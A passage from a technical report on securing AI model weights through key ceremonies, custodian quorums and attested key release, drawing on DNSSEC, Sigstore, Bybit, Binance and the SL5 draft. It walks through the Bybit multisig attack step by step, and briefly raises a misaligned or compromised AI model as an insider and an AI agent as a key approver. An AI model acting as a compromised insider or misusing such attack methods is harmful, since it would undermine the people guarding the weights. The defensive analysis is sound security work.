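10. Couriers take the other site's backups there, and the staff restore them onto its HSMs at a later ceremony.

The hash check shows that the computer is running the image IANA publishes, which anyone can download and examine, but it doesn't show that the image is free of flaws. Anyone can likewise check the key by hashing the public key that resolvers use today and comparing the result with the fingerprint the witnesses heard in 2024. *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, by Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, describes the formats and channels through which resolver operators get the public key.

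Witnesses cannot see inside the HSM. If its random number generator were weak, the ceremony would look exactly the same.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every smart card to 11223344. Because the policy is public, the PIN protects nothing, and security depends on possession of the cards. The transport rules are stricter. Couriers must already hold a trusted role, and if IANA loses track of a backup in transit, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it. A new key goes into service only after its backups are in the safes at every site.

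In a routine signing ceremony, participants also have to confirm that the file they received is the one Verisign sent. A Verisign representative can read the file's hash aloud, in person or over speakerphone, or the software can check the file's link to the previous one.

IANA streams the ceremonies live and publishes a record afterwards. The record for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in August, includes the script with handwritten notes, footage from three cameras, the system image with its hash, and logs from the computer and the HSM. An independent accounting firm audits the operation every year, and IANA keeps its audit data for at least a decade.

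Departures from the script, called exceptions, are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), a Crypto Officer reports that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception in his two years in the role. A witness reading the record should therefore check what the exceptions were, since having exceptions means little by itself.

### Why three of seven, and why five of seven

Each site has its own seven Crypto Officers, and any three can activate its HSMs. Another seven volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of these holders are needed to rebuild it. They keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places near their homes.

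The practice statement sets a target for both arrangements. If 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance that enough of them end up in the right roles to collude should be below one in a million. IANA doesn't say why the two thresholds differ, but the number of staff roles involved may explain it. If each staff role has two holders, the chance that a given role has at least one dishonest holder is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Using the key requires four such roles, while reaching the encrypted backups requires only three, because the credentials safe can stay shut.

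| Arrangement | Enough dishonest volunteers | Enough dishonest volunteers and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, 3 of 7 (actual) | 1 in 266 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| Recovery, 3 of 7 | 1 in 266 | 1 in 290,000 |
| Recovery, 4 of 7 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Recovery, 5 of 7 (actual) | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 180 million |

Meeting the target takes at least four share holders. The fifth matters if the staff are not independent of one another, which is plausible because they all work for the same organisation or its affiliate. If that organisation, or a government with power over it, corrupted all the staff at once, only the middle column would count.

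Even the middle column is optimistic for the Crypto Officers. The 2022 procedure allows staff to force open an officer's deposit box when the officer's key is unavailable. The cards are inside and the PIN is public, so staff acting together could activate the HSM without any officer. They would have to do this on camera and break boxes and bags that the officers will inspect at the next ceremony. The officers therefore make it difficult to use the key secretly, but they can't prevent its use. The share holders keep their cards outside the building, where staff have no access to them.

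A threshold of three is also convenient, because officers travel to ceremonies from several continents and a ceremony can go ahead even if four of the seven are missing. Recovery may never happen. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the volunteers should expect an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after its announcement. Losing three shares would block recovery, but IANA asks each holder for proof of possession every year, and working copies of the key remain in the HSMs at both sites. If all of those copies failed too, IANA could generate a new signing key, though everyone who runs a resolver would have a difficult month.

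### Sigstore's root: five keys and no shared room

Sigstore, a service that open-source developers use to sign software, chose a lighter design. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes a plan for five keyholders from different companies and regions to join a live stream. Each would create a new key on a hardware token, a small device that signs without revealing its key. They would publish the public keys on GitHub, where viewers could check them as they appeared. All five would then sign a file called the root metadata.

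The root metadata lists the keys that users' software should trust, including those of Sigstore's certificate authority and its public log. According to Sigstore's repository, at least three of the five keyholders must sign each new version by default, which is the multiple-signature arrangement from the previous section. A keyholder who loses a token needs no backup, because the other four can sign a new version that lists a replacement key.

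In Sigstore's early ceremonies, an elected conductor led the participants through rounds of adding keys and signing files. Sigstore's *root signing* describes a public folder named "defunct" for attempts that produced invalid files. Keyholders signed on their own computers, with the token in a USB port, when prompted in a chat channel. In the newer process, they review each proposed change on GitHub, and Sigstore expects each of them to submit a signature once per signing event. In *Rewriting Root Signing*, Kukkonen (2024) gives several past incompatibility incidents as part of the background to the change.

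| | DNS root | Sigstore root |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | One key, with copies in HSMs at two sites | Five separate keys on five tokens |
| Needed to sign | Three officers and at least four staff, in one building | Three keyholders, anywhere |
| What a verifier sees | One signature | Which keyholders signed |
| Evidence of good conduct | Seals, cameras, witnesses, annual audit | Public files and signatures |
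| After a loss | Restore a backup, or replace the root key | Other keyholders approve a new token |

Sigstore's process is faster and doesn't depend on one building or country. Both DNS sites are in the United States, and APNIC's volunteer worries that the government could keep foreign officers out. But no camera or second person observes Sigstore's signing, and someone who infects a keyholder's computer can display a harmless file while the token signs a different one. The same attack on three keyholders would be enough to replace the root. All the keyholders use the same signing tool, so one malicious update could reach three of them at once.

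IANA could not easily copy the design, because resolvers worldwide check for one signature from one key. An AI developer has more freedom with its own software. It could have five keyholders sign the list of software measurements that its key broker accepts. Because signatures can't decrypt weights, it could use a DNS-style ceremony for the key that encrypts them.

### Setup ceremonies, whose secrets must disappear

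Some events that cryptographers call ceremonies have the opposite purpose, which is to ensure that no one knows the secret. The cryptocurrency Zcash needed a set of public numbers for its privacy system, and computing them required a secret number, tau. Anyone who knew tau afterwards could counterfeit coins without detection. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, needed similar numbers for checking data, and anyone who knew the tau used to compute them could fake the checks. Neither network needs tau once the public numbers exist.

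Zcash's Powers of Tau ceremony, which began in 2017, and Ethereum's KZG ceremony of 2023 both passed a list of numbers from one contributor to the next. Each contributor picks a random secret r, raises the first number on the list to the power r, the second to the power r², and so on, then deletes r. With the toy numbers from the previous section (powers of 8 modulo 103, exponents modulo 17) and a list of only two entries:

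```
contributor 1, r = 3:    8^3   = 100     8^9   = 76     tau = 3
contributor 2, r = 5:    100^5 = 66      76^25 = 79     tau = 15
contributor 3, r = 4:    66^4  = 76      79^16 = 30     tau = 60 → 9
```

The final list contains 8 to the power tau and 8 to the power tau², for a tau of 9 that no contributor has seen. Suppose contributors 1 and 3 kept their secrets and pool them. They know tau is 12 times the second contributor's number, but that number could be anything from 1 to 16, and each possibility gives a different tau. Finding the right one requires solving a discrete logarithm, which is easy only with toy numbers like these. Tau therefore stays secret as long as one contributor picks a random number and deletes it, even if all the others are dishonest.

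Contributors also publish proofs that they built on the previous list, and anyone can check that the final powers fit together, so a dishonest contributor can't corrupt the result unnoticed. But nobody can check that contributors deleted their numbers. Ethereum dealt with this by letting anyone join, and it collected more than 140,000 contributions. Participants who deleted their own number don't have to trust the others, only the program they ran. A flaw in widely used software could still expose many contributions at once.

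A key for model weights can't get the same protection, because it has to remain usable. If five people each contribute a random part, one honest contributor is enough to make the key unpredictable when it is generated. But someone must then keep the parts or the finished key, and if the quorum allows for lost parts, one honest custodian isn't enough. In a 3-of-5 scheme, at least three custodians must be honest to prevent a dishonest quorum, and they must stay honest for as long as the key protects anything.

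Witnesses also matter more for a key that people keep, because no calculation can show whether someone photographed a smart card or left the HSM alone with an unauthorised person. A setup ceremony, by contrast, leaves a transcript that anyone can verify mathematically years later.

### An illustrative script for a weight root key

The following script is an example for a hypothetical AI developer, not a standard or any company's procedure. The developer has two sites with two HSMs each. It wants a symmetric 256-bit root key that encrypts its wrapping keys and never leaves an HSM unencrypted. Any three of seven officers can activate an HSM. A separate backup key encrypts copies of the root key. An HSM splits the backup key into shares for seven recovery custodians, any four of whom can rebuild it.

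The recovery threshold is lower than IANA's because losing this key could mean losing the weights. At the 10% loss rate assumed in the previous section, a 5-of-7 scheme fails 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a 4-of-7 scheme.

Several of the smaller precautions come from Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure and holds its own DNSSEC ceremonies. For example, its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017) has participants check the backup power supply, and its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) calls for anyone who handles equipment to wear short sleeves or roll up their sleeves.

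Preparation, in the weeks before:

1. The security team writes the script and rehearses it on a spare HSM with a throwaway key. It then sends the final version to every participant.
2. Two engineers separately build the ceremony software from its source code and compare hashes. Each participant receives the hash on paper.
3. The HSM manufacturer ships the devices in sealed bags and sends the serial numbers by another route.
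4. The administrator confirms the attendance of all seven officers, all seven recovery custodians, two witnesses from outside the company and an auditor. Nobody has two roles.

Device checks, on the day:

5. The administrator asks whether anyone in the room is a stranger to the others, and the participants collect phones and watches in a locker outside.
6. One witness reads out every bag and serial number while another compares them with the manufacturer's list.
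7. The administrator opens the laptop to show that it has no disk or wireless card, and starts it from a read-only disc. Everyone compares the disc's hash with their own paper copy.
8. The administrator wipes both HSMs and displays their empty key lists and firmware versions.

Generation:

9. The administrator issues cards to the seven officers and sets both HSMs to require three. Two officers then try to activate the first HSM, which must refuse. A third inserts a card, and it must accept.
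10. The first HSM generates the root key and the backup key. For each key it displays a check value, a short result from applying the key to a fixed public message. The witnesses write both values down.

Backup:

11. The first HSM encrypts the root key with the backup key, and the administrator saves two copies for each site.
12. The first HSM splits the backup key into seven shares and writes one to each custodian's card.

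Test decryption:

13. The laptop creates a file of random data and records its hash. It encrypts the file with a new data key, which it protects with a wrapping key, which the root key encrypts in turn. The administrator deletes the original file and the unencrypted keys, and switches the first HSM off.
14. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 try to rebuild the backup key in the second HSM, which must refuse. Custodian 4 joins them, and the HSM restores the root key. The check value must match, the file must decrypt, and its hash must be the one on record.
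15. The administrator wipes the root and backup keys from the second HSM, and custodians 4 to 7 repeat the recovery. Every share has then worked at least once.

No real weights are in the room at any point, so a leak during the test can't expose them.

Closing and record:

16. The participants seal the cards, backups and HSMs in numbered bags and sign the annotated script. The custodians take their shares away separately.
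17. Couriers deliver the second site's backups. Staff and custodians repeat the restoration and test there before the key encrypts any real weights.
18. On the day of the ceremony the developer publishes a hash of the complete record, so that nobody can alter it later without detection. The auditor keeps the recordings. The developer publishes the script, the check values and a list of exceptions, but withholds the custodians' names and the places where they keep their shares.

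The published record proves less than IANA's. Anyone can match the DNS root's public key with the fingerprint from its ceremony, but a symmetric key has no public half, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer later encrypts its weights with this key or another one. An auditor could have a production HSM recompute the check value. A match would show that the HSM holds the key, but not that every copy of the weights is encrypted with it.

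| Stage | Stop if | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | A seal, serial number or hash doesn't match; a required person is missing; a camera fails | Lock the devices away, investigate and set a new date |
| Generation to test | A check value differs; a share fails; an HSM accepts too few cards; an unsealed card or backup leaves the witnesses' sight | Wipe both HSMs, destroy the cards and backups, and generate a new key |
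| Transport | A bag arrives damaged, or a courier cannot account for it | Destroy every copy; the key never encrypts real weights |

Under IANA's procedure, the administrator consults the internal witness and then decides how to handle an unplanned event. Under Packet Clearing House's procedure, the participants must agree on a resolution before they continue. Requiring agreement suits this script better, and the outside witnesses should have a veto, because the administrator works for the developer and will be under pressure to finish. Until the key encrypts its first real weight file, starting again takes a day or two and some travel.

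## What custodians and witnesses can be relied on for

The script for a weight root key protects the key only if the people in it behave as expected. With a quorum of t of n custodians, the owner relies on five premises:

1. No t custodians will agree to misuse the key.
2. Nobody will coerce or deceive t custodians at the same time.
3. At least t custodians can get to the key when its owner needs it.
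4. No more than n − t custodians will lose their shares.
5. The custodians who approve a request understand what it will do.

The owner cannot use the key if too few custodians turn up or too many lose their shares. If any of the other premises fails, somebody can misuse the key.

### Keeping the shares

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) finished a month of online voting but could not decrypt the result. According to heise online's *WTF*, three trustees had each generated a key pair, and counting the votes required all three private keys. One trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake."

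The IACR had chosen a 3-of-3 quorum so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual votes, but losing any one key would lock it out. At the 10% loss rate assumed earlier, that happens 27% of the time. Yung resigned as a trustee, and for the repeat election the IACR switched to 2 of 3 and introduced a set procedure for handling the keys.

Under the new quorum, any two trustees can collude successfully, which the old quorum was meant to prevent. A reader of Schneier's post suggested requiring three of five trustees instead. This would preserve the original protection against two colluding trustees and still work if two keys were lost, but the IACR would need to find two more trustees.

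The IACR could at least ask its members to vote again, which costs far less than retraining a model. Regular tests of the shares, like the yearly proof of possession that IANA asks for, help only if the key can be rebuilt without every share. If a test finds that one share is missing in a 3-of-5 scheme, the other four custodians can rebuild the key and issue a new set of shares, whereas in a 3-of-3 scheme the test reveals the loss sooner but cannot repair it.

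### Turning up

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root signing ceremony in El Segundo, IANA's staff and contractors tried to open a safe to replace its ageing lock, but could not. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling triggered the lock's defences against break-ins.

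The Crypto Officers, volunteers from several continents, had planned to stay for two days at most. In APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), one of them reports that three could stay longer, exactly the number the HSM requires. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February. The signatures were for April to June, so the delay had no effect on the internet.

By then the next ceremony, due on 23 April in Culpeper, was in doubt because of the pandemic. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) list four options in order of preference:

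- Option A was to go ahead as planned, with at least three volunteers.
- Option B was to use only volunteers living in the United States. Culpeper had three, so the ceremony would fail if one of them fell ill.
- Option C was to use only staff from the Los Angeles area, at the El Segundo site.
- Option D was to stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to turn off DNSSEC checking.

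Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July, so IANA held one with seven people in the building. Four volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to four staff members. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), the volunteers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which staff were to open only during the ceremony so that each volunteer could check the key's condition over the video link.

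They signed nine months of keys instead of three. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows only one more ceremony before October 2021, which also covered nine months.

Slack in the schedule helped on both occasions. In February IANA had weeks to spare, and in April it created more slack by signing ahead, although this left valid signatures for future keys in storage. A developer can't build up the same reserve for a weight key, because a stock of decrypted data keys is what a thief wants. The developer needs spare custodians instead, preferably some who can reach the site without flying. Roles are dispersed worldwide to prevent collusion, but Davies calls this dispersal "your worst enemy" in recovering from an event like the pandemic.

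### Understanding what they approve

On 21 February 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from the company's offline store of funds. The approval gave thieves control of the store, which held more than $1.4 billion.

Bybit used Safe, a wallet program that pays out only when enough authorised keys have signed, in this case at least three. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack:

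1. The thieves took over the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter the code of Safe's website.
2. The altered code did nothing unusual until it recognised one of Bybit's signers.
3. When that signer approved a transfer, the code replaced it with a different instruction and sent this to the signer's wallet for signing.
4. Once it had the signature, the code put the details of the original transfer back, so the other signers probably saw nothing odd on the website.
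5. When the thieves had enough signatures, they submitted the hidden instruction themselves.

The instruction made Bybit's wallet run a small program with the wallet's own authority. The program's function was called "transfer", like an ordinary payment, but it changed the address at which the wallet looks up its rules. The thieves supplied the new rules, which let them take everything.

The signers had one more chance to notice the difference, on the devices that held their keys. Some devices can't display the details of an instruction, so their users have to sign without seeing them. Others can, but most of what they show is addresses and long strings of digits. The important difference was a field that read 1 instead of 0, which made the wallet run outside code. Bybit had legitimately approved an instruction of this type in January, so even a careful signer might have let it through. Communications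 of the ACM reports that the signers did not verify the full details on the device.

No key leaked, and the quorum rule worked as configured. A larger quorum would not have helped, because all the signers relied on the same website. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, and an internal service that checks each transaction against a fixed policy. Since the wallet accepted valid signatures from anyone, the service could reliably block a theft only if it held one of the required keys.

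Custodians of a weight key face a similar problem when a request asks them to release a data key to a machine whose measurement is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. They can't tell from the string whether the software behind it is safe. If they compare it with an "approved" value shown on the same web page as the request, an attacker who controls the page can make the two match. Each custodian needs to get the expected value from another source, such as a paper copy from people who built the software independently. A short list of permitted requests also makes unusual requests easier to notice.

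### When nobody asks the custodians

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance, in October 2026. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it had found no evidence that a private wallet key had leaked. The thieves had submitted withdrawals through a service container, a packaged program running inside Binance's systems.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's later report. In June an engineer who worked on the wallet systems downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and sent another employee a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI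 tool to take over two more engineers' machines. On one of these they found permission to deploy containers. Nine days later they deployed one and ran the script that started the theft.

Binance also mentions an "advanced transaction-authorisation method", quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), but doesn't explain it there. According to the published account, the attackers gained the ability to put their own software where it could reach the signing system, which then signed for them. The account doesn't describe anyone tricking a human approver, the way the Bybit thieves did.

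A developer guarding weights therefore needs to protect more people than just the custodians. An engineer who can deploy software next to a key broker, or change its approval policy, may be able to obtain a data key without involving any custodian. Both actions should also need a quorum.

### Collusion and coercion

None of the published accounts of these incidents describes a conspiracy among custodians, but this is weak evidence for the premise because a successful conspiracy might leave little trace. The April 2020 ceremony is a better test, because IANA had to hold it without independent people in the room. Everyone on site worked for ICANN or its affiliate.

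When Davies outlined the plan on a mailing list for DNS operators, Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the volunteers' credentials in their absence "will shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN's board also recognised that a staff-only ceremony might reduce trust. IANA tried to compensate by streaming the ceremony, having the auditor watch remotely, and giving the volunteers a private video call where they could object.

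The volunteers agreed to the arrangement, and their agreement matters for trust. But they had no veto, because IANA could have drilled open their deposit boxes, as it had for two volunteers who were resigning. Myasoedov was right that the volunteers' physical presence is part of what the public trusts, but remote observers could still watch for some kinds of misuse.

Davies says IANA's design aims primarily to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. A weight key needs stronger protection, because replacing it after a theft would be too late. Some of its shares should be kept where the developer's staff cannot reach them, even by drilling into a safe.

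Coercion is hardest to resist when it comes from someone with power over several custodians at once, such as an employer or a government. The Register reported that IANA needed a special waiver to enter its own facility during the 2020 lockdown, and a government could presumably refuse such a waiver.

A developer can limit this risk by capping the number of custodians in each country and at each employer. A cap of t − 1 prevents one authority from forcing a quorum to act, and a cap of n − t prevents it from blocking use of the key. In a 4-of-7 scheme both caps are three, so the custodians need to come from at least three countries, for example split three, two and two. Caps don't help against an authority that controls the building with the only HSM. They also don't prevent deception, because a false web page can fool custodians in any country.

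A compulsory delay between approval and use would give a threatened custodian or a colleague some time to raise the alarm. It would also slow a genuine emergency recovery, so the owner should decide in advance who can shorten the delay. IANA had a similar problem in 2020, when it found that nobody had clearly defined the conditions for a staff-only ceremony.

### What a witness can and cannot see

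A witness can confirm much of what happens in a room, but each observation leaves something open.

| What the witness checks | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The people present | Enough authorised people took part | Whether they made a deal beforehand or are acting under threat |
| Seals and serial numbers | The equipment is the same as last time, and nobody opened the bag without leaving a trace | Whether someone altered the device before the first sealing |
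| The software's hash | The computer uses the expected software, if whatever calculated the hash is honest | Whether that software has a flaw |
| A displayed fingerprint or check value | People can recognise the same key later | Whether the key is random and whether another copy exists |
| The HSM refusing two cards and accepting three | The HSM enforced the quorum in this test | Whether a hidden command gets around it |

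Displayed output needs particular care, because a screen shows whatever its software sends to it. Bybit's signers approved a malicious transaction that their screens showed as legitimate. Comparing the output of two machines from different suppliers is better evidence than having ten people look at one machine.

No witness can see a weak random number generator inside a device. Fortune (2026) reports one such flaw in Coldcard, a device that stores Bitcoin keys offline. A 2021 software update changed how it generated recovery phrases, the lists of words from which an owner can restore a key. Engineers at the financial technology company Block found that the devices had stopped using strong randomness.

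Witnesses can reduce their dependence on the HSM by adding randomness of their own. A hundred rolls of a fair die provide about 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit key, and an HSM that accepts outside input could combine them with its own random numbers. But the witnesses can't easily check that the HSM used the rolls. If they repeat the calculation on another machine, that machine will hold a copy of the key. They can safely do this check with a throwaway key, but they then have to trust that the HSM generates the real key the same way.

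Anyone who did not see the key being created can't tell whether an earlier copy exists. Witnesses also can't rule out other copies of the weights, because someone may have copied them during training, before they were encrypted.

Remote witnesses see less than people in the room because they depend on where someone points the camera, and they can't pick up a bag to examine its seal. But they are harder to intimidate on the spot, and many more people can check the same step from a recording. The best arrangement probably includes both remote and in-person witnesses.

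### Personnel rules in the SL5 standard

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes detailed rules for the people who guard weights, though version 0.1, from March 2026, is only a preliminary draft. It would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the position's access to the most capable models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
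|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form, closer monitoring | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also accept dual authorisation; give notice of travel |
| SenL-5, for weight custodians | Same interviews; intensive monitoring of their use of sensitive systems | Also follow custodian protocols; restrictions after leaving the job |

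The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. The organisation repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if monitoring raises a concern.

Dual authorisation, the draft's name for dual control, applies to privileged actions that the organisation selects, especially those involving protected models or their keys. At least one person involved in any operation on weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The organisation can enforce dual authorisation with split knowledge or with software that requires several approvals. The draft also adopts NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two people to collude.

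The rules for physical access are stricter. Everyone except SenL-5 staff, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times in areas that house protected systems, and two authorised people must always be present there. A large data centre could need many escorts, and each additional SenL-5 holder is another person a foreign intelligence service can approach.

The rules deal mainly with disloyalty. They would probably have helped less in the case of the Binance employee who fell for a fake job offer, since by all accounts he was deceived, and a background check doesn't measure how someone reacts to a convincing recruiter. The attackers also needed less than five months from the first infection to the theft, so screening every 13 months could easily have missed the whole campaign. Continuous monitoring and limits on what one infected computer can do seem more useful here.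 The draft does extend the sensitivity levels to outside developers, which is relevant to Bybit, where the attack began at a supplier.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. Companies can consult only the sources legally available to them, and the expected attackers are the most capable states. In their draft, they suggest three ways to involve a government: classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority. Government checks might catch a foreign agent whom a company would miss. They would also give that government some influence over who becomes a custodian, which is a drawback if one purpose of the quorum is to reassure other countries.

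The draft also treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider, but it has no measures specific to that threat yet. Until it does, a cautious developer would not count an AI agent as one of the two people who approve a key's release.

### Public custodians or secret ones

Publicity is fairly safe when a custodian's credential is useless without access to the building and the other custodians. IANA's volunteers, for example, work in public. In July 2025 one of them announced on APNIC's blog that the next trip to Culpeper would be in November. Anyone planning a kidnapping or a bribe could read this four months in advance, but would gain little from a single volunteer, who has a key to one deposit box inside a guarded building.

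When custodians are named publicly, outsiders can check whether they are independent of the organisation and of each other, ask them what they saw, and hold them responsible. For example, the IACR's members learned which trustee had lost his key, and he gave up the role. If custodians are secret, the public has to trust what the organisation says about how many there are and whether they all report to the same manager.

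The case for keeping custodians' names secret is stronger when they take their shares home, where the locks are ordinary and an attacker could threaten their families. Binance's experience shows that information about who does what is useful to attackers even when the first break-in fails. But the names may not stay secret, because colleagues notice who goes to the same building every quarter, and someone who steals a calendar or a travel booking can work out who the custodians are. A developer should choose a quorum that would still be safe if the list of custodians leaked.

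For a weight key, it makes sense to give the two roles to different people. Witnesses should be named publicly, since the public needs to be able to believe them and they hold nothing worth stealing. Custodians' names can stay confidential, provided an outside auditor knows them, meets them in person and reports how many work for each employer and live in each country. The public would then have to trust the auditor about the custodians, but would not have to rely on the developer alone.

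## Storing and releasing the keys that encrypt model weights

Custodians may meet for a ceremony a few times a year, but a company that serves a model to the public loads the weights around the clock. If it runs 2,000 servers and each restarts once a week, a server needs a data key about every five minutes. People asked to approve that many requests would soon approve them without reading them.

The usual way out is to approve a rule in advance and have software apply it. In a design that keeps the custodians in charge, they control the root key and sign a release policy, which lists the conditions a machine must meet. A key broker checks each request against the policy and releases the data key without asking anyone. For a hypothetical developer, the policy might look like this:

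```
model          M7, third release
wrapping key   W12
loader         measurement 9f3c...e1
processor      TEE on, debugging off, approved firmware
accelerators   confidential mode on, approved firmware
limit          400 releases a day
valid          1 January to 31 March
version        18 (replaces 17)
signatures     any 3 of 5 custodians
```

At a ceremony, the custodians use the root key to load wrapping key W12 into the broker's own HSM, then return the root key to the safe. If each model has its own wrapping key, a thief who takes over this broker can decrypt M7 but not the developer's other models.

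IANA does something similar when it signs three months of DNS keys in one sitting, but its participants can inspect the exact keys they are signing. These custodians instead approve every future request that fits a description, including requests nobody anticipated.

The policy needs dates and a version number because signatures don't expire on their own. Without those fields, an attacker who found a flaw in last year's loader could give the broker last year's policy, with its genuine signatures, and get the key released to the flawed loader. But once a policy expires, machines can't load the model. If the custodians can't meet in March to renew it, the service loses capacity through April as servers restart.

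### One release, step by step

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, is an open standard for this exchange. The steps below follow Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, with the key wrapping that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

1. The loader, the program that will decrypt the weights, starts inside a TEE and generates a temporary key pair called the transport key. It asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
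2. The processor signs an attestation that ties together the challenge, the loader's measurement and the public half of the transport key. If the policy covers accelerators, they provide attestations for the same launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures, follows each certificate chain up to the chip manufacturer's root key, and makes sure that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
4. The broker compares the measurements and settings with the policy. If anything differs, the exchange ends here.
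5. The loader sends the wrapped data key, which the developer stores beside the weight file. The broker unwraps it, encrypts it with the transport public key and returns it. Only this TEE can open the result.
6. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in the TEE's memory. The processor encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that they end up in a region of the accelerator's memory that hardware firewalls close off from the host computer.

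Each check stops a different attack:

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Single-use challenge | An attacker replays an old attestation from a machine that has since changed |
| Transport key in the attestation | The host forwards a genuine attestation but substitutes its own public key, and receives the data key |
| Accelerator attestation | A genuine TEE sends the weights to an accelerator with debugging switched on |
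| Revocation status | A thief uses an attestation key that the manufacturer already knows has leaked |
| Measurement | A genuine TEE runs the attacker's program |

Step 5 normally relies on public-key encryption, which leaves it vulnerable to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. The step has only one recipient, so ordinary ML-KEM can protect against them. In March, Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, announced early availability of a product that uses ML-KEM this way.

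The measurement check is useful only as far as people know what the measured program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader with no secrets in it, so that everyone involved can read its source code. One party then publishes the finished program, and the others build it themselves and check that the two match. This works only if every stage, from compiling the code to packaging the image that goes into the TEE, gives identical results. A generic loader also saves the custodians work, because it can serve many models and rarely changes, and they have to sign another policy each time it does.

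### Who sets the policy and who enforces it

The exchange matters most when the weights leave the developer's own buildings. A bank or a ministry may want to run a proprietary model on its own machines so that its data stays there, while the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this situation, with an example implementation that uses components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities among several parties, four of which matter most for the keys:

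| Party | Controls | Should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, their encryption and the release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Key-release authority | The broker, its HSM and the list of approved measurements | Administrative access to the machines running the model |
| Platform operator | The machines, their firmware, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys or the memory of the running TEE |
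| Customer | The data that goes in, and who may use the service | Unencrypted weights or model keys |

The model provider writes the key release policy, but someone else can enforce it. This division keeps the platform's administrators from reading the weights off a disk, or out of memory with standard tools, though they can still switch the machines off.

NVIDIA also lists threats the design doesn't cover, including vulnerable code inside the TEE, physical attacks, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. If the broker accepts only policies signed by a quorum of three custodians, a compromised broker administrator can't approve a new measurement alone. NVIDIA's architecture leaves such arrangements to the parties.

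Corvex's product uses NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA's list of exclusions is a good reason not to believe the claim in Corvex's press release that the product's protection is "a certainty".

### What the Weight Custody Manifest's tests show

OPAQUE's September 2026 standard, WCM, puts the release conditions in a signed document that accompanies the model. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, and that "WCM protects the model from the customer." The standard is so far a developer preview, with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public suite of 91 tests.

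The tests come in four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, and the reference code passes all of them. But the suite uses synthetic certificate roots instead of the manufacturers' real ones and skips the cryptographic verification of GPU attestations. Passing therefore shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that the code would correctly verify a real chip's attestation or reject a forged one from a GPU. The public demonstration shows even less, because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

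OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence than the test suite, though a developer would still have to repeat it on the machines it plans to use. OPAQUE further reports that two independent builds of the toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds make it harder to tamper with the compiled version, but any flaw in the source code would appear in both. No test of this kind helps if an attacker has extracted a chip's attestation key, because the attacker's signatures will be valid.

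WCM is also meant to let the model's owner withdraw access later. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique's post for the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that authorisation has to stay current after the first release. This is difficult because a server that already has the data key may run for months without requesting it again. The loader can be written to renew its authorisation every day, for example, and to erase the key and the weights if the renewal fails. The owner can confirm this from the source code before approving the measurement, but with daily renewal, the service also goes down if the broker is down for a day.

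### Where the broker runs

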